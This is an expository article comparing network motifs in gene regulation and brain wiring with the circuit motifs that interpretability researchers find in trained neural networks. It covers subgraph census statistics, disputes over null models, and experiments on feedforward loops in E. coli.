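# Recurring circuit motifs in trained neural networks and the network-motif idea from systems biology

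## What a motif is, in cells and in trained networks

A motif is a small pattern of connections that recurs in a larger network. Systems biologists, who study how the parts of a cell work together, gave the word a statistical meaning. In *Network motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) reserved it for patterns that occur significantly more often in a network than in randomized networks, and they found such patterns in biochemistry, neurobiology, ecology and engineering. In 2020, researchers in interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks, borrowed the word for arrangements they kept finding among the connections of a neural network that classifies images. Both groups hoped to learn something about every network that contains a pattern by understanding the pattern itself, but they require different evidence before calling a pattern a motif.

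### Gene regulation as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) and links (edges) between pairs of them, and in a directed graph each edge is an arrow. Gene regulation can be drawn as a directed graph. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene for it into RNA, a step called transcription. Proteins called transcription factors attach to the DNA near a gene and change the rate of copying. An activator raises the rate and a repressor lowers it, in the extreme case switching the gene on or off. Transcription factors are themselves products of genes, so a biologist can draw an arrow from each factor's gene to every gene the factor controls, and mark it plus for activation or minus for repression.

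In bacteria the node is often an operon, a run of neighbouring genes that the cell copies together onto one RNA molecule. The choice of node affects which patterns appear. Suppose a factor X regulates an operon that contains the gene for a second factor, Y, and another gene, Z, and that Y also regulates this operon. If operons are the nodes, there is an arrow from X to the operon and an arrow from the operon to itself. If genes are the nodes, X, Y and Z form a triangle. Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2006), in *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, used operons when they counted triangles in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, to avoid counting cases like this. Deciding what to treat as a node is harder for neural networks.

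### The feedforward loop

The triangle is called the feedforward loop, and it is one of the most common network motifs in gene regulation. Node X acts on node Z both directly and through node Y. Despite the word "loop", no connection leads back to X.

Each of the three edges can be positive or negative, which gives eight versions. The overall sign of a route is the product of the signs along it: two minuses make a plus, because repressing a repressor raises the output. The loop is coherent when

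sign(X→Z) = sign(X→Y) × sign(Y→Z)

and incoherent when the two sides differ. Whatever signs the indirect route has, one choice for the direct edge makes the loop coherent and the other makes it incoherent, so there are four versions of each.

*E. coli* has both coherent and incoherent feedforward loops among the circuits that control its use of sugars. The two examples here begin with CRP, an activator that becomes active when glucose runs out. In the arabinose system, CRP activates the gene for a second activator, AraC, and the two together activate the genes for using arabinose. All three edges are positive, so the loop is coherent. In the galactose system, which Mangan and colleagues studied, CRP activates *galETK*, an operon the cell needs to use galactose. CRP also activates the gene for GalS, which represses *galETK*. The direct route is positive and the indirect one negative, so this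 loop is incoherent. It is part of a larger circuit, in which GalS also represses its own gene and another repressor, GalR, acts on the same operon.

Biologists care about the signs because mathematical models predict that loops with different signs differ in timing. A coherent loop in which Z needs both X and Y should switch Z on only after a delay. An incoherent loop can bring Z to its final level sooner than a single arrow from X would.

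### Features, weights and circuits

An artificial neural network is also a directed graph with signed edges. Its nodes are neurons, simple units that sit in layers, and each neuron holds a number, its activation, which depends on the input. In the image classifier that gave interpretability its motifs, a neuron adds up the activations of the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

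aⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ + bⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the earlier layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and bⱼ is a constant. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit the training examples. Because no engineer chooses the weights individually, researchers have to study the trained network to find out what a given neuron does.

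That classifier is InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced its design in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, and their 22-layer version set a new standard in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognizing what photographs contain. According to Distill, an online machine learning journal, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one. It is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same weights at every position in the image. A connection between two neurons can therefore be a small grid of weights, such as five by five, with one for each relative position.

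A feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to, such as a curved edge at a particular angle. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects cars. The car-detecting neuron, in the middle-to-late part of the network, is connected by its weights to earlier neurons that detect windows in the upper part of its patch of the image and wheels in the lower part. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons respond to can read this rule from the weights.

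A single neuron is often a poor node. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no property that would explain the mixture. They therefore allowed a feature to be a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of several neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (*The Missing Curve Detectors*, 2024) later applied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active directions. The method found features that were missing from the graph drawn in 2020 because they could not be seen by examining neurons one at a time, including extra curve detectors that belong with a family researchers had already studied at length.

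### Transformers and attribution graphs

Current language models are transformers. They take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main kinds of layer. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information at one position in the text, and attention layers move information between positions. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers read.

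The residual stream lets an early feature act directly on a much later one, so a graph of a transformer can contain a feedforward loop, in which X feeds both Y and Z, and Y also feeds Z. Circuits as Olah and colleagues defined them cannot contain this loop because their edges join only adjacent layers. If X feeds Y in the next layer and Y feeds Z in the layer after that, a direct edge from X to Z would have to skip a layer.

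The usual graph for this purpose is the attribution graph. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a substitute for the MLP layers out of features that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret than neurons. Then they run a single prompt and compute how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The strength of the edge from a source s to a target t is

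A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight that links the two on that prompt. If the source is inactive the edge vanishes, however large the weight. An attribution graph is therefore a record of influence on one occasion, whereas a gene network or a circuit in InceptionV1 is a map of standing connections.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20 percent, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Their method also holds attention fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved, which Kamath and colleagues set out to explain.

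### How the word crossed over

Researchers noticed recurring patterns in trained networks before they called them motifs. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began trying in 2018 to explain neurons in terms of their weights. Gabriel Goh extended the work and noticed a recurring arrangement in which negative weights make a feature more specialized. *Zoom In* credits Goh in its contribution notes with the first of "what we now call motifs", and Nick Cammarata with the link to systems biology. According to its acknowledgments, Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry introduced Cammarata to the idea.

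*Zoom In*, published in March 2020, mostly defends three deliberately speculative claims: that networks contain meaningful features, that the circuits connecting those features can be studied rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different models (universality). In a few sentences between the second and third claims, headed "Circuit Motifs", Olah and colleagues report repeatedly seeing the same abstract patterns in InceptionV1 and other models, and they name three.

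- **Equivariance.** The network has several copies of one feature, such as curve detectors at different angles, and rotating the image shifts activity from one copy to another.
- **Unioning over cases.** Separate pathways detect dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right, and a later neuron responds to either.
- **Superposition.** Having built a dedicated car detector, the network spreads the car feature in the next layer over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons, and that it works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

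They borrowed the biological term because understanding one motif helps a researcher understand every graph where it occurs. They cited Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* and suggested that motifs might matter more than individual circuits in the long run, though they wanted to have a set of well-understood circuits first.

Motifs are attractive because studying circuits takes so much work. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a talk that same year, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, after systematic study with many techniques. Researchers who had to start afresh with every circuit would make slow progress on larger models.

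### Two meanings of one word

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a circuit motif as "a recurring, abstract pattern found in circuits" and gives the biological usage as its inspiration. It leaves out the comparison with chance by which Milo and colleagues defined a network motif. Under their definition, a pattern might occur a thousand times in a network without being a motif, if randomized networks contain it about as often. A set of randomized networks used for this comparison is called a null model. Biologists are sometimes loose in their wording too. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (2024) describes motifs simply as subgraphs that recur and often carry out a function, but it reports its counts of feedforward loops in 122 gene-network models alongside the numbers that a null model predicts.

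The things being compared also differ in kind. A feedforward loop is a specific wiring pattern that a computer can search for, whereas equivariance is a symmetry among the weights of a whole family of features, and many different wirings can have it. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls equivariance a kind of circuit motif analogous to those of systems biology, but says it could also be seen as a larger-scale structure, since a given type is often widespread in some layers and rare in others. Superposition fits the biological idea of a motif least well. It is a way of spreading features across neurons, so it is visible when the graph's nodes are neurons. If the nodes are features instead, a car feature spread over dog neurons becomes a single node like any other.

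Comparing a motif's count with chance would also be harder in a trained network than in a cell. Olah listed circuit motifs among the open questions in the same slides. He noted that the traditional study of motifs relies on highly sparse graphs, in which most pairs of nodes have no edge, and asked whether anything analogous exists for neural networks. In a neural network, nearly every neuron may have some weight, often a tiny one, to nearly every neuron in the next layer, so an investigator has to decide which weights are large enough to count as edges before counting motifs.

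The two senses of "motif" need separate names. A *network motif* is a small wiring pattern that occurs significantly more often than in comparable randomized networks. A *circuit motif* is a recurring abstract pattern that researchers recognize across circuits, usually without testing its frequency this way. Shared vocabulary can hide the difference. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses Alon's term "coherent feedforward loop" for a case where one feature influences another both directly and through an intermediate. The shape matches, but the paper does not test the pattern's frequency against randomized graphs.

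Researchers can find that a pattern occurs many times without learning what it does, or explain convincingly what it does in three circuits without learning whether it is common. A circuit motif could be useful to them without being statistically surprising, provided that it works in much the same way wherever they find it.

The car detector in InceptionV1 is a case study of one arrangement in one model. Universality, in its strongest form, would be close to a law, but in 2020 its proponents described the evidence for it as anecdotal. Motifs might offer knowledge that is more general than a case study but less general than a law. A researcher can recognize unioning over cases in an unfamiliar network by finding separate detectors that feed a common one, even if none of them detects dog heads. Recognizing the motif is useful if it lets the researcher predict the results of further measurements,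 such as which inputs will stop activating the common detector after someone cuts one of the pathways. A pattern loose enough to fit any network would not support such predictions, and a pattern that occurs in only one architecture would still be a case study. The question is whether the patterns that researchers call motifs avoid both problems.

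## Counting patterns in gene and brain networks

A computer can count how often a pattern occurs in a gene or brain network. Deciding which randomized networks to compare that count with is harder, and biologists have argued about it since 2004.

### The subgraph census

Three nodes can form 13 connected patterns of arrows, and four nodes can form 199. The feedforward loop is one of the 13. Another is the feedback loop, in which X acts on Y, Y on Z, and Z on X. In a subgraph census, a program finds every connected group of three or four nodes in a network and records the pattern each group forms.

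The program then makes randomized copies of the network. It repeatedly picks two edges at random, X₁→Y₁ and X₂→Y₂, and swaps their targets to give X₁→Y₂ and X₂→Y₁, unless one of the new edges already exists. This degree-preserving randomization scrambles the wiring but keeps each node's number of incoming edges (its in-degree) and outgoing edges (its out-degree). Preserving degrees matters because real networks have hubs. A transcription factor that controls a hundred operons belongs to many triangles simply because it has so many edges. It also controls a hundred operons in the randomized copies, so the comparison accounts for those triangles.

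Finally, the program repeats the census on a large number of randomized copies, often 1,000, and computes a Z-score for each pattern:

Z = (N_real − mean of N_rand) / (standard deviation of N_rand)

A Z-score of 10 means the real count is ten standard deviations above the average count in randomized copies of the network. The P value is the share of those copies in which the pattern occurs at least as often as in the real network.

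Milo and colleagues describe several added safeguards in their paper's *Supplementary Web material*. When they tested three-node patterns, they also preserved the number of two-way connections at each node. When they tested four-node patterns, they preserved the counts of all 13 three-node patterns, so that a four-node pattern would not stand out just because it contained a common three-node pattern. They called a pattern a motif only if P was below 0.01, it occurred at least four times with completely different nodes, and its count exceeded the random average by more than 10 percent.

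### Motifs in *E. coli*

Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science published the first detailed application, *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002). They used an existing database and a literature search to assemble a network of 424 operons and 577 interactions, involving 116 transcription factors, and compared it with 1,000 randomized networks. The Z-scores below are calculated from the averages and standard deviations for the randomized networks.

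| Structure | Real network | Randomized networks | Z | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent feedforward loops | 34 | 4.4 ± 3 | 9.9 | below 0.001 |
| Incoherent feedforward loops | 6 | 2.5 ± 2 | 1.75 | about 0.03 |
| Operons in large single-input modules | 68 | 28 ± 7 | 5.7 | below 0.01 |
| Pairs of operons with the same two regulators | 203 | 57 ± 14 | 10.4 | below 0.001 |

The calculation gives (34 − 4.4)/3 ≈ 9.9 for the coherent loop and (6 − 2.5)/2 = 1.75 for the incoherent loop. The coherent loop is clearly a network motif. The incoherent loop would fail the 0.01 threshold that Milo and colleagues used later that year, even though the galactose system contains one. They accepted that their method would miss patterns that are important to the cell but not unusually frequent.

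A single-input module is a group of operons regulated by a single transcription factor, which either activates all of them or represses all of them. The factor ArgR, for example, controls five operons for making the amino acid arginine. Shen-Orr and colleagues found 24 systems with modules of three or more operons, but their statistical evidence concerns modules of more than 13. Modules that large seldom arise by chance, because another factor would usually regulate at least one of the operons.

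Their third motif, the dense overlapping regulon, is a layer of operons controlled by a shared set of transcription factors, usually in a different combination for each operon. The 203 pairs in the table show that regulators share targets far more than chance would predict, but not where one regulon ends and the next begins. To set those boundaries, Shen-Orr and colleagues used a clustering algorithm, which identified six regulons, and they noted that other rules would produce somewhat different ones. Single-input modules and dense overlapping regulons can be any size, so even in the founding study two of the three motifs were not fixed patterns of three or four nodes.

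The *E. coli* data contained no feedback loops among different operons. More than 80 percent of the randomized networks also had none, so the absence of these loops does not establish a design principle.

Shen-Orr and colleagues also checked whether gaps in the data could have produced the motifs. All three motifs remained highly significant when the team removed or rearranged a quarter of the connections at random. The team built its randomized networks by cutting every arrow in half and joining the loose ends at random, and got identical results by swapping edges. That agreement is reassuring because the cutting method can favour some networks over others. In *Reply to "Comment on 'Subgraphs in random networks'"*, members of Alon's group and a co-author called swapping "more uniform".

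### From genes to neurons, food webs and chips

Milo and colleagues applied the same method to networks with nothing physical in common. Their *E. coli* network had 519 edges, which is the original 577 minus the 58 cases in which a factor regulates its own operon. They also examined yeast genes, seven food webs, electronic circuits, links between web pages, and the neurons of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm whose nervous system was the first that biologists mapped completely. For the worm, they drew an edge only when one neuron had at least five synapses (junctions) onto another.

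| Network | Nodes | Edges | Feedforward loops | Randomized networks | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 424 | 519 | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Yeast genes | 685 | 1,052 | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Worm neurons | 252 | 509 | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| A forward-logic chip | 10,383 | 14,240 | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

These networks also share a four-node motif, the bi-fan, in which two nodes both act on the same two targets. The worm's neural network and the logic chips share the bi-parallel motif, in which X acts on Y and Z, and both of these act on W. Milo and colleagues suggested that the networks resemble each other because they all process information.

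In food webs, by contrast, feedforward loops were rarer than in the randomized webs. With arrows running from predator to prey, such a loop represents a predator that eats both another animal and that animal's prey. All seven food webs had the bi-parallel as a motif, and five had the simple chain of three species. In the network of web pages, the motifs consisted largely of pages that link to each other. One class of circuits, which multiply fractions, had three- and four-node feedback loops.

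The excess is much smaller in the worm than in the other networks in the table. The worm has about 40 percent more feedforward loops than its randomized copies, whereas *E. coli* has almost six times as many as its own copies and the chip about two hundred times as many, yet the loop is called a motif in all three.

Z-scores tend to rise with network size, so they are a poor way to compare networks of different sizes. The three fraction-multiplying circuits have nearly the same design but contain 122, 252 and 512 nodes. They have 10, 20 and 40 three-node feedback loops, compared with 1 ± 1 in each set of randomized copies, and their Z-scores are 9, 18 and 38.

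Alon's group dealt with this in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2004). They took the Z-scores of all the small patterns in a network and rescaled them to form a vector of length 1, the significance profile:

SPᵢ = Zᵢ / √(Σⱼ Zⱼ²)

If a network had only two patterns, with Z-scores of 3 and −4, its profile would be (0.6, −0.8). A larger network with scores of 30 and −40 would have the same profile. When networks were compared by profile, ones that had seemed unrelated fell into a few groups with very similar profiles. One group contained the gene networks of microorganisms. Another contained neuronal wiring, protein signalling networks and the gene networks that guide development. Networks of links between web pages had profiles similar to those of social networks, and networks linking each word to the words that follow it had similar profiles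 in different languages.

Networks with similar profiles may have formed in different ways. *STDP-driven networks and the C. elegans neuronal network* (2010) describes a simulation in which every neuron starts out connected to every other. A learning rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. After the weak synapses disappeared, the remaining network had a profile much like the worm's, although the simulation did not select for any three-node pattern.

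### The dispute over the null model

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) objected to the whole approach in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, published in *Science* that August. They pointed out that a worm's neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. If X connects to Y and Y to Z, all three probably lie close together, so X is likely to connect to Z as well. Swapping edges ignores distance and destroys these local clusters, so the real network will have more triangles than its randomized copies, whether or not the triangles serve a function.

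They demonstrated this with a toy network of 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid, in which the probability of a connection fell with distance. They built in no preference for any pattern. The feedforward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel still all had Z-scores above 2 when compared with 2,000 degree-preserving randomizations. Milo and colleagues had reported these same motifs in the worm.

Rules that don't involve distance can also produce this effect. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues grew networks by preferential attachment, in which each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Feedforward loops were significantly overrepresented when every edge ran from an older node to a newer one, and significantly underrepresented when the edges had random directions. Neither version of the rule selects for or against feedforward loops, yet the standard test would suggest that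 evolution had favoured them in the first case and selected against them in the second.

This does not affect the counts, but it changes how they should be interpreted. A high Z-score rules out the hypothesis that a network is random apart from its degrees. It does not show that natural selection favoured the pattern, because many processes unrelated to the pattern's function also produce networks that are not random in that sense. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues extended this argument to the superfamilies, noting that a null model that allows for distance may suit neurons but be wrong for genes, so measuring both against the same null model could make different networks appear similar.

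Alon's group published a *Response to comment on "network motifs"* (Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2004) in the same issue. Itzkovitz and Alon gave the mathematics in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, where they calculated how often each pattern should occur when distance alone governs the connections. Their results describe how the expected count of a pattern with n nodes and g edges changes as the number of nodes in the network, N, grows and the average number of connections per node stays fixed. In a fully random network, the count scales as N to the power n − g. For a triangle the exponent is zero, so the count stays constant. In a geometric network the count grows in proportion to N, because each neighbourhood contributes its own triangles. Any pattern with at least as many edges as nodes will therefore become a motif if a geometric network is large enough.

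That supports much of the critics' case, but it also gives a way to test their explanation. Distance alone should produce every kind of triangle, including feedback loops. Each side of a triangle can point either way, which makes eight arrangements. Two run in a circle, forming feedback loops, and the other six are feedforward loops, so a network shaped only by distance should have one feedback loop for every three feedforward loops. In the worm, Itzkovitz and Alon found a ratio of about 1 to 22 for all connections and 0 to 40 for those of five or more synapses.

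Signals in the worm tend to flow one way, from sensory neurons, which are mostly in the head, to motor neurons. If every connection pointed the same way along the body, no feedback loop could close. Itzkovitz and Alon also tested whether this directionality could explain the network's patterns. A strongly one-directional model came close to the full network's ratios for patterns without two-way connections, but it could not account for the two-way connections. It also failed for the strong connections, where two four-node patterns predicted in a ratio of 0.8 to 1 occurred in a ratio of 0.08 to 1. Itzkovitz and Alon concluded that a further constraint, based on biological function, also shaped the network. Their results show that distance and direction are not enough in the models they tried, but they inferred the role of function by elimination, and other constraints could explain the remaining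 differences.

A later count shows how much the result depends on the null model. Badhwar and Bagler (2016), in *A distance constrained synaptic plasticity model of C. elegans neuronal network*, counted 3,776 feedforward loops among 277 of the worm's neurons. Random networks matched only for the numbers of neurons and connections had 438 ± 22, which gives a Z-score of 151. Random networks that also matched each neuron's degrees had 1,700 ± 58, which lowers the Z-score to about 36. Badhwar and Bagler's model, which kept the degrees and also made connections rarer with distance, accounted for the abundance of feedforward loops. However, they did not compare feedback loops, which much of Itzkovitz and Alon's argument depends on.

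Loose null models are still in use. *Discovering Motifs to Fingerprint Multi-Layer Networks* (2024) compares the worm's network with 1,000 random networks that match only its numbers of nodes and links, and reports that, for almost all layers and motif types, chance cannot explain the counts. Because nearly every pattern passes this test, we can learn little about any one pattern from its result.

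### Patterns that overlap

Even with a suitable null model, the pattern counts in a census are not independent. Degree-preserving swaps keep the number of two-step paths essentially fixed, so each path that closes into a triangle leaves one fewer open chain. An excess of feedforward loops therefore forces a shortage of some other pattern, and the two findings are largely the same evidence.

Feedforward loops also share nodes. In yeast, two regulators, GLN3 and DAL80, jointly control a cluster of 17 genes, according to Gorochowski, Grierson and Di Bernardo (2018), in *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*. This cluster contains 17 feedforward loops, one for each target, and 136 bi-fans, one for each pair of targets (17 × 16 / 2). Gorochowski and colleagues measured this overlap in ten biological, engineered and social networks, and in every one the loops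 shared more nodes than expected from their number alone. In the *E. coli* and yeast gene networks, two of the twelve possible ways for a pair of loops to overlap made up 80 to 90 percent of cases.

They also found the feedforward loop overrepresented in every network they tested, including the food web of Little Rock Lake in Wisconsin. Milo and colleagues had reported the loop to be underrepresented in their seven food webs, one of which was Little Rock Lake's.

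Exponential random graph models offer a way to handle patterns that depend on one another. Such a model gives each possible network G a probability

P(G) ∝ exp(θ₁s₁(G) + θ₂s₂(G) + …)

where each s is the count of some structure, such as edges, two-way connections or feedforward loops, and a computer fits all the coefficients θ to the real network together. A positive coefficient for feedforward loops means that a network with more of them is more probable than one with fewer, if the other counts in the model are the same. The statistician can then ask whether the loops are still in excess once the model allows for the other structures. Someone still has to choose which structures to include, so the problem of the null model returns as a problem of model choice, though at least the assumptions are written into the formula.

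### Labelled neurons and whole brains

The worm census treats all neurons alike, which can hide the pattern a biologist would most expect. A chain of three neurons does not stand out in the plain count. Qian, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Colored motifs reveal computational building blocks in the C. elegans brain*, labelled each neuron as sensory, motor or interneuron (a neuron that links others). They then compared the network with copies that had the same wiring but shuffled labels. In this comparison, the chain from sensory neuron to interneuron to motor neuron was the most overrepresented three-node pattern. Because the wiring never changes, a high score shows that cell types are related to wiring, but it does not measure how common chains are.

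Researchers can also shuffle the signs of connections (whether each one excites or inhibits), and the choice of method greatly changes the result. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) sorted the worm's three-neuron patterns into 710 types according to which connections excite and which inhibit. They predicted signs from the chemical that the sending neuron releases and the receptors on the receiving neuron, but the signs of 1,530 of the 3,638 connections remained unknown. When they shuffled the chemicals among the neurons and worked out the signs again, 38 patterns were overrepresented and 9 underrepresented. When they shuffled the signs directly, 147 were overrepresented and 148 underrepresented.

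Both methods keep every connection in place, but shuffling signs directly can give a neuron inputs that its receptors could not produce, and the chemical shuffle lets the balance of excitation and inhibition vary widely from one randomized network to the next. Szilagyi and colleagues ran a second count that included patterns embedded in denser ones. In that count, two patterns were overrepresented according to one method and underrepresented according to the other. Most of the overrepresented patterns remained so in checks for unknown and wrongly predicted signs. The notable exception was the feedforward loop with three excitatory connections, which has the same all-positive form as the arabinose loop in *E. coli*.

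Biologists can now count motifs in much larger nervous systems. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons, and *The connectome of an insect brain* maps the whole brain of a fruit fly larva, with 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses. The network is highly recurrent, with nested loops and shortcuts that skip layers, unlike the *E. coli* gene network, which lacks feedback. For the adult fly, *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports how common two- and three-node motifs are among about 130,000 neurons, how strong their connections are and which chemicals they use, and compares them with the wiring of other animals. About 30 percent of the neurons belong to a "rich club" of highly connected cells. With so many hubs, a null model that ignored degrees would be badly misleading. In a network this large, even a slight excess of a motif can have an enormous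 Z-score, so the ratio of real to random counts is more informative.

Preserving degrees may not be enough for a fly either. *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure* (2024) finds that a realistic model of samples of fly, mouse and human brain needs both the neurons' degrees and the distances between them. Cell types matter as well. In the fly brain, signals from smell neurons pass through several synapses before they reach the neurons that carry motor commands. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports that standard randomization of a simplified version of this wiring sends about a tenth of the smell output straight to those neurons. Such an edge can be the one that bypasses the middle neuron in a feedforward loop, so a motif census could compare the fly with networks that have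 many direct connections its brain lacks.

*Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis* (2026) illustrates how large the effect of cell types can be, although it does not measure motifs. It follows a walker that moves at random along the connections of a male fly's central nervous system. A score near 1 means that the walker takes a long time to spread through the whole network. The real wiring scores 0.945. Randomized networks that keep each neuron's number of connections score about 0.15, but those that also keep the number of connections between each pair of cell types score 0.945. The number of connections between cell types therefore accounts for the whole difference, with no further contribution from how individual neurons are wired.

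## Testing what a motif does in living cells

To find out what the most common motifs do, biologists wrote equations for them, predicted how each would respond to a signal, and measured the response in living bacteria. The measurements largely matched the predictions. Critics correctly objected that the same wiring can behave in many other ways, so the dispute shifted to how much of a circuit's behaviour is determined by its wiring.

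### A delay from two equations

Shen-Orr and colleagues published equations for the coherent feedforward loop alongside their counts. They assumed that the cell makes Z only while X is active and Y is above a threshold, a rule known as an AND gate. The amounts of Y and Z then follow

dY/dt = F(X) − aY

dZ/dt = F(X)F(Y) − aZ

where F is a switch that equals 1 when its input is at least 0.5 and 0 when it is lower. The first term in each equation is production. The second is loss, because the cell breaks proteins down and dilutes them as it grows. Shen-Orr and colleagues set a to 1, which makes the unit of time the average lifetime of a protein molecule. Under a lasting signal, both proteins level off at 1.

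Suppose X switches on at time zero, when the cell contains no Y or Z. Y rises as

Y(t) = 1 − e^(−t)

and reaches 0.5 at t = ln 2, or about 0.69 lifetimes. The cell makes no Z before then. If X switches off sooner, Y falls back without having reached the threshold, and the signal produces no Z at all. A signal that lasts one full lifetime leaves 0.31 lifetimes for making Z, which peaks at about 0.26, roughly a quarter of the level it would reach under a lasting signal.

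When X switches off, by contrast, F(X) becomes zero and production of Z stops at once, however much Y remains. The Z already in the cell then decays, and half of it is gone after 0.69 lifetimes.

A simple chain, in which X acts on Y and Y acts on Z, would filter out the same short pulses. But after a long signal, the chain would keep making Z until Y had fallen from 1 to 0.5, which takes 0.69 lifetimes. The direct arrow from X to Z makes the shutdown fast.

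The delay grows with the threshold. If Y must reach a level T, the delay is ln(1/(1 − T)) lifetimes, or 0.11 lifetimes for a threshold of 0.1 and 2.3 for a threshold of 0.9. If a second short pulse arrives before Y has decayed, Y starts from a higher level and may cross the threshold. Shen-Orr and colleagues found qualitatively similar dynamics when they replaced the switch with a smooth curve, although a short pulse then produces a little Z instead of none.

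### Changing the gate or the signs

With an OR gate, the arrows and their signs stay the same, but either regulator alone can drive production of Z. X can therefore start production without a delay. When a long signal ends, Y remains above its threshold for another 0.69 lifetimes, and the cell continues making Z during that time. The loop now keeps production going through short gaps in the signal instead of filtering out short pulses.

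| Circuit | Delay before production of Z starts | Delay before it stops, after a long signal |
|---|---|---|
| Single arrow from X to Z | 0 | 0 |
| Chain from X to Y to Z | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Coherent loop with an AND gate | 0.69 | 0 |
| Coherent loop with an OR gate | 0 | 0.69 |

The most common incoherent loop is the type found in the galactose system, where Y represses Z. Suppose the cell makes Z at full rate until Y reaches 0.5, and at a lower rate r afterwards. Z rises to 0.5 in the first 0.69 lifetimes and then moves towards r. If r is zero, Z forms a pulse, falling towards zero while the signal is still on.

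If r is 0.2, Z overshoots and then settles at 0.2. It passes 0.1, half its final level, after 0.11 lifetimes. A gene under a single arrow with the same final level would have to make Z at the lower rate from the start and would take 0.69 lifetimes to get halfway. The incoherent loop is more than six times as fast in this example because its starting rate can be much higher than the rate that maintains the final level.

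Negative autoregulation, in which a transcription factor represses its own gene, also speeds up the response, and it needs only a single node. A strong promoter (the stretch of DNA where transcription starts) makes the protein quickly, and production falls off as the protein approaches its own repression threshold. This speeds up only the factor itself and any genes that share its operon, whereas an incoherent loop can speed up any target. Negative autoregulation can also make cells more alike, since a cell with too much of the protein makes less of it. Positive autoregulation slows the response and widens the differences between cells. If strong enough, it can split a population into cells with a high level of the protein and cells with a low level.

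For the single-input module, Shen-Orr and colleagues assigned thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 to three genes controlled by one transcription factor. The genes switch on in that order as the factor's activity rises and switch off in reverse order as it falls. The arrows from the factor to the genes are all alike, so the order comes entirely from the thresholds.

### Experiments in *E. coli*

Biologists can follow a gene's activity in living cells by joining a copy of its promoter to a gene for a fluorescent protein. Brighter cells have made more of the protein. Alon's group did most of the tests of motifs, using systems in *E. coli* whose wiring was already well known.

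In the arabinose system, the coherent loop has an AND gate, and its first regulator, CRP, responds to a small molecule, cAMP. Alon's group added cAMP and compared the arabinose genes with the lactose genes, which CRP activates without a loop. The arabinose genes turned on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes. When the group removed the cAMP, there was no such delay. Brief surges of cAMP occur naturally when *E. coli* moves between growth conditions, and they last about as long as the delay, so the loop may keep the cell from making enzymes in response to a signal that soon ends. However, the two sugar systems differ in more than the presence of the loop, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that alters the loop.

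*A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression* (Kalir, Mangan and Alon, 2005) describes such an experiment on the genes for flagella, the rotating filaments *E. coli* uses to swim. The activator FlhDC switches on a second activator, FliA, and their effects on the flagella genes add together, much as in an OR gate. The genes responded without delay when FlhDC became active but stayed on for about an hour after its activity ended, roughly the time a cell needs to build a flagellum. Deleting the gene for FliA, which is Y in this loop, removed the shutoff delay that the model attributes to Y and left the rest of the system in place.

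In the galactose system, Mangan and colleagues tested whether an incoherent loop speeds up a response. They grew cells on a little glucose and plenty of another sugar, mannose, so that the glucose ran out while the cells were still growing, and they measured fluorescence about every three minutes. The galactose promoter overshot and reached half its final level after 0.34 of a cell generation. Under a single arrow, a stable protein should take one generation, because only growth dilutes it. Three comparisons supported the role of the loop:

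- The lactose promoter, which CRP activates without a loop, took more than one generation.
- The galactose promoter also took more than one generation when the cells received D-fucose, a molecule that detaches the repressor GalS from the DNA.
- A galactose promoter without the main binding site for the repressor took about one generation.

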